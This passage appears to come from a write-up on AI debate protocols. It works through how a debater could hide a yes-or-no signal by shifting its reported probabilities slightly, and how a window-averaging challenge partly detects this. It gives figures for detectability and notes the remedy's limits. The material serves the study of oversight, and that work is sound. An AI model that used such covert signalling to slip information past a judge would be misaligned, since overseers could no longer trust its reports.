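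In the worked example, Alice conveys a hidden yes or no by shifting each probability she reports slightly up or down. Under the published rules, with the least sensitive kind of argument, shifts smaller than about 1 in 2,400 change her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. The information conveyed grows with the square of the shift times the number of steps, so a shift of nearly 1 in 2,400 would take about 5.8 million steps to reveal much of a single yes or no. That is a lot of steps, but the rules are meant for very long computations.

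As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over many steps as well as the error in a single step. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a steady shift does not. Over a window of 10,000 steps, an honest Bob could expose a steady shift of 1 in 15,000, and Alice would then win at most one debate in 150. To keep her shift below that level, she would need about forty times as many steps to convey the same information. However, the judge would have to check every report in the window instead of just one. The remedy applies only to probabilities that Alice shifts steadily in one direction, so it would not stop a debater from choosing which of ten real defects to mention.
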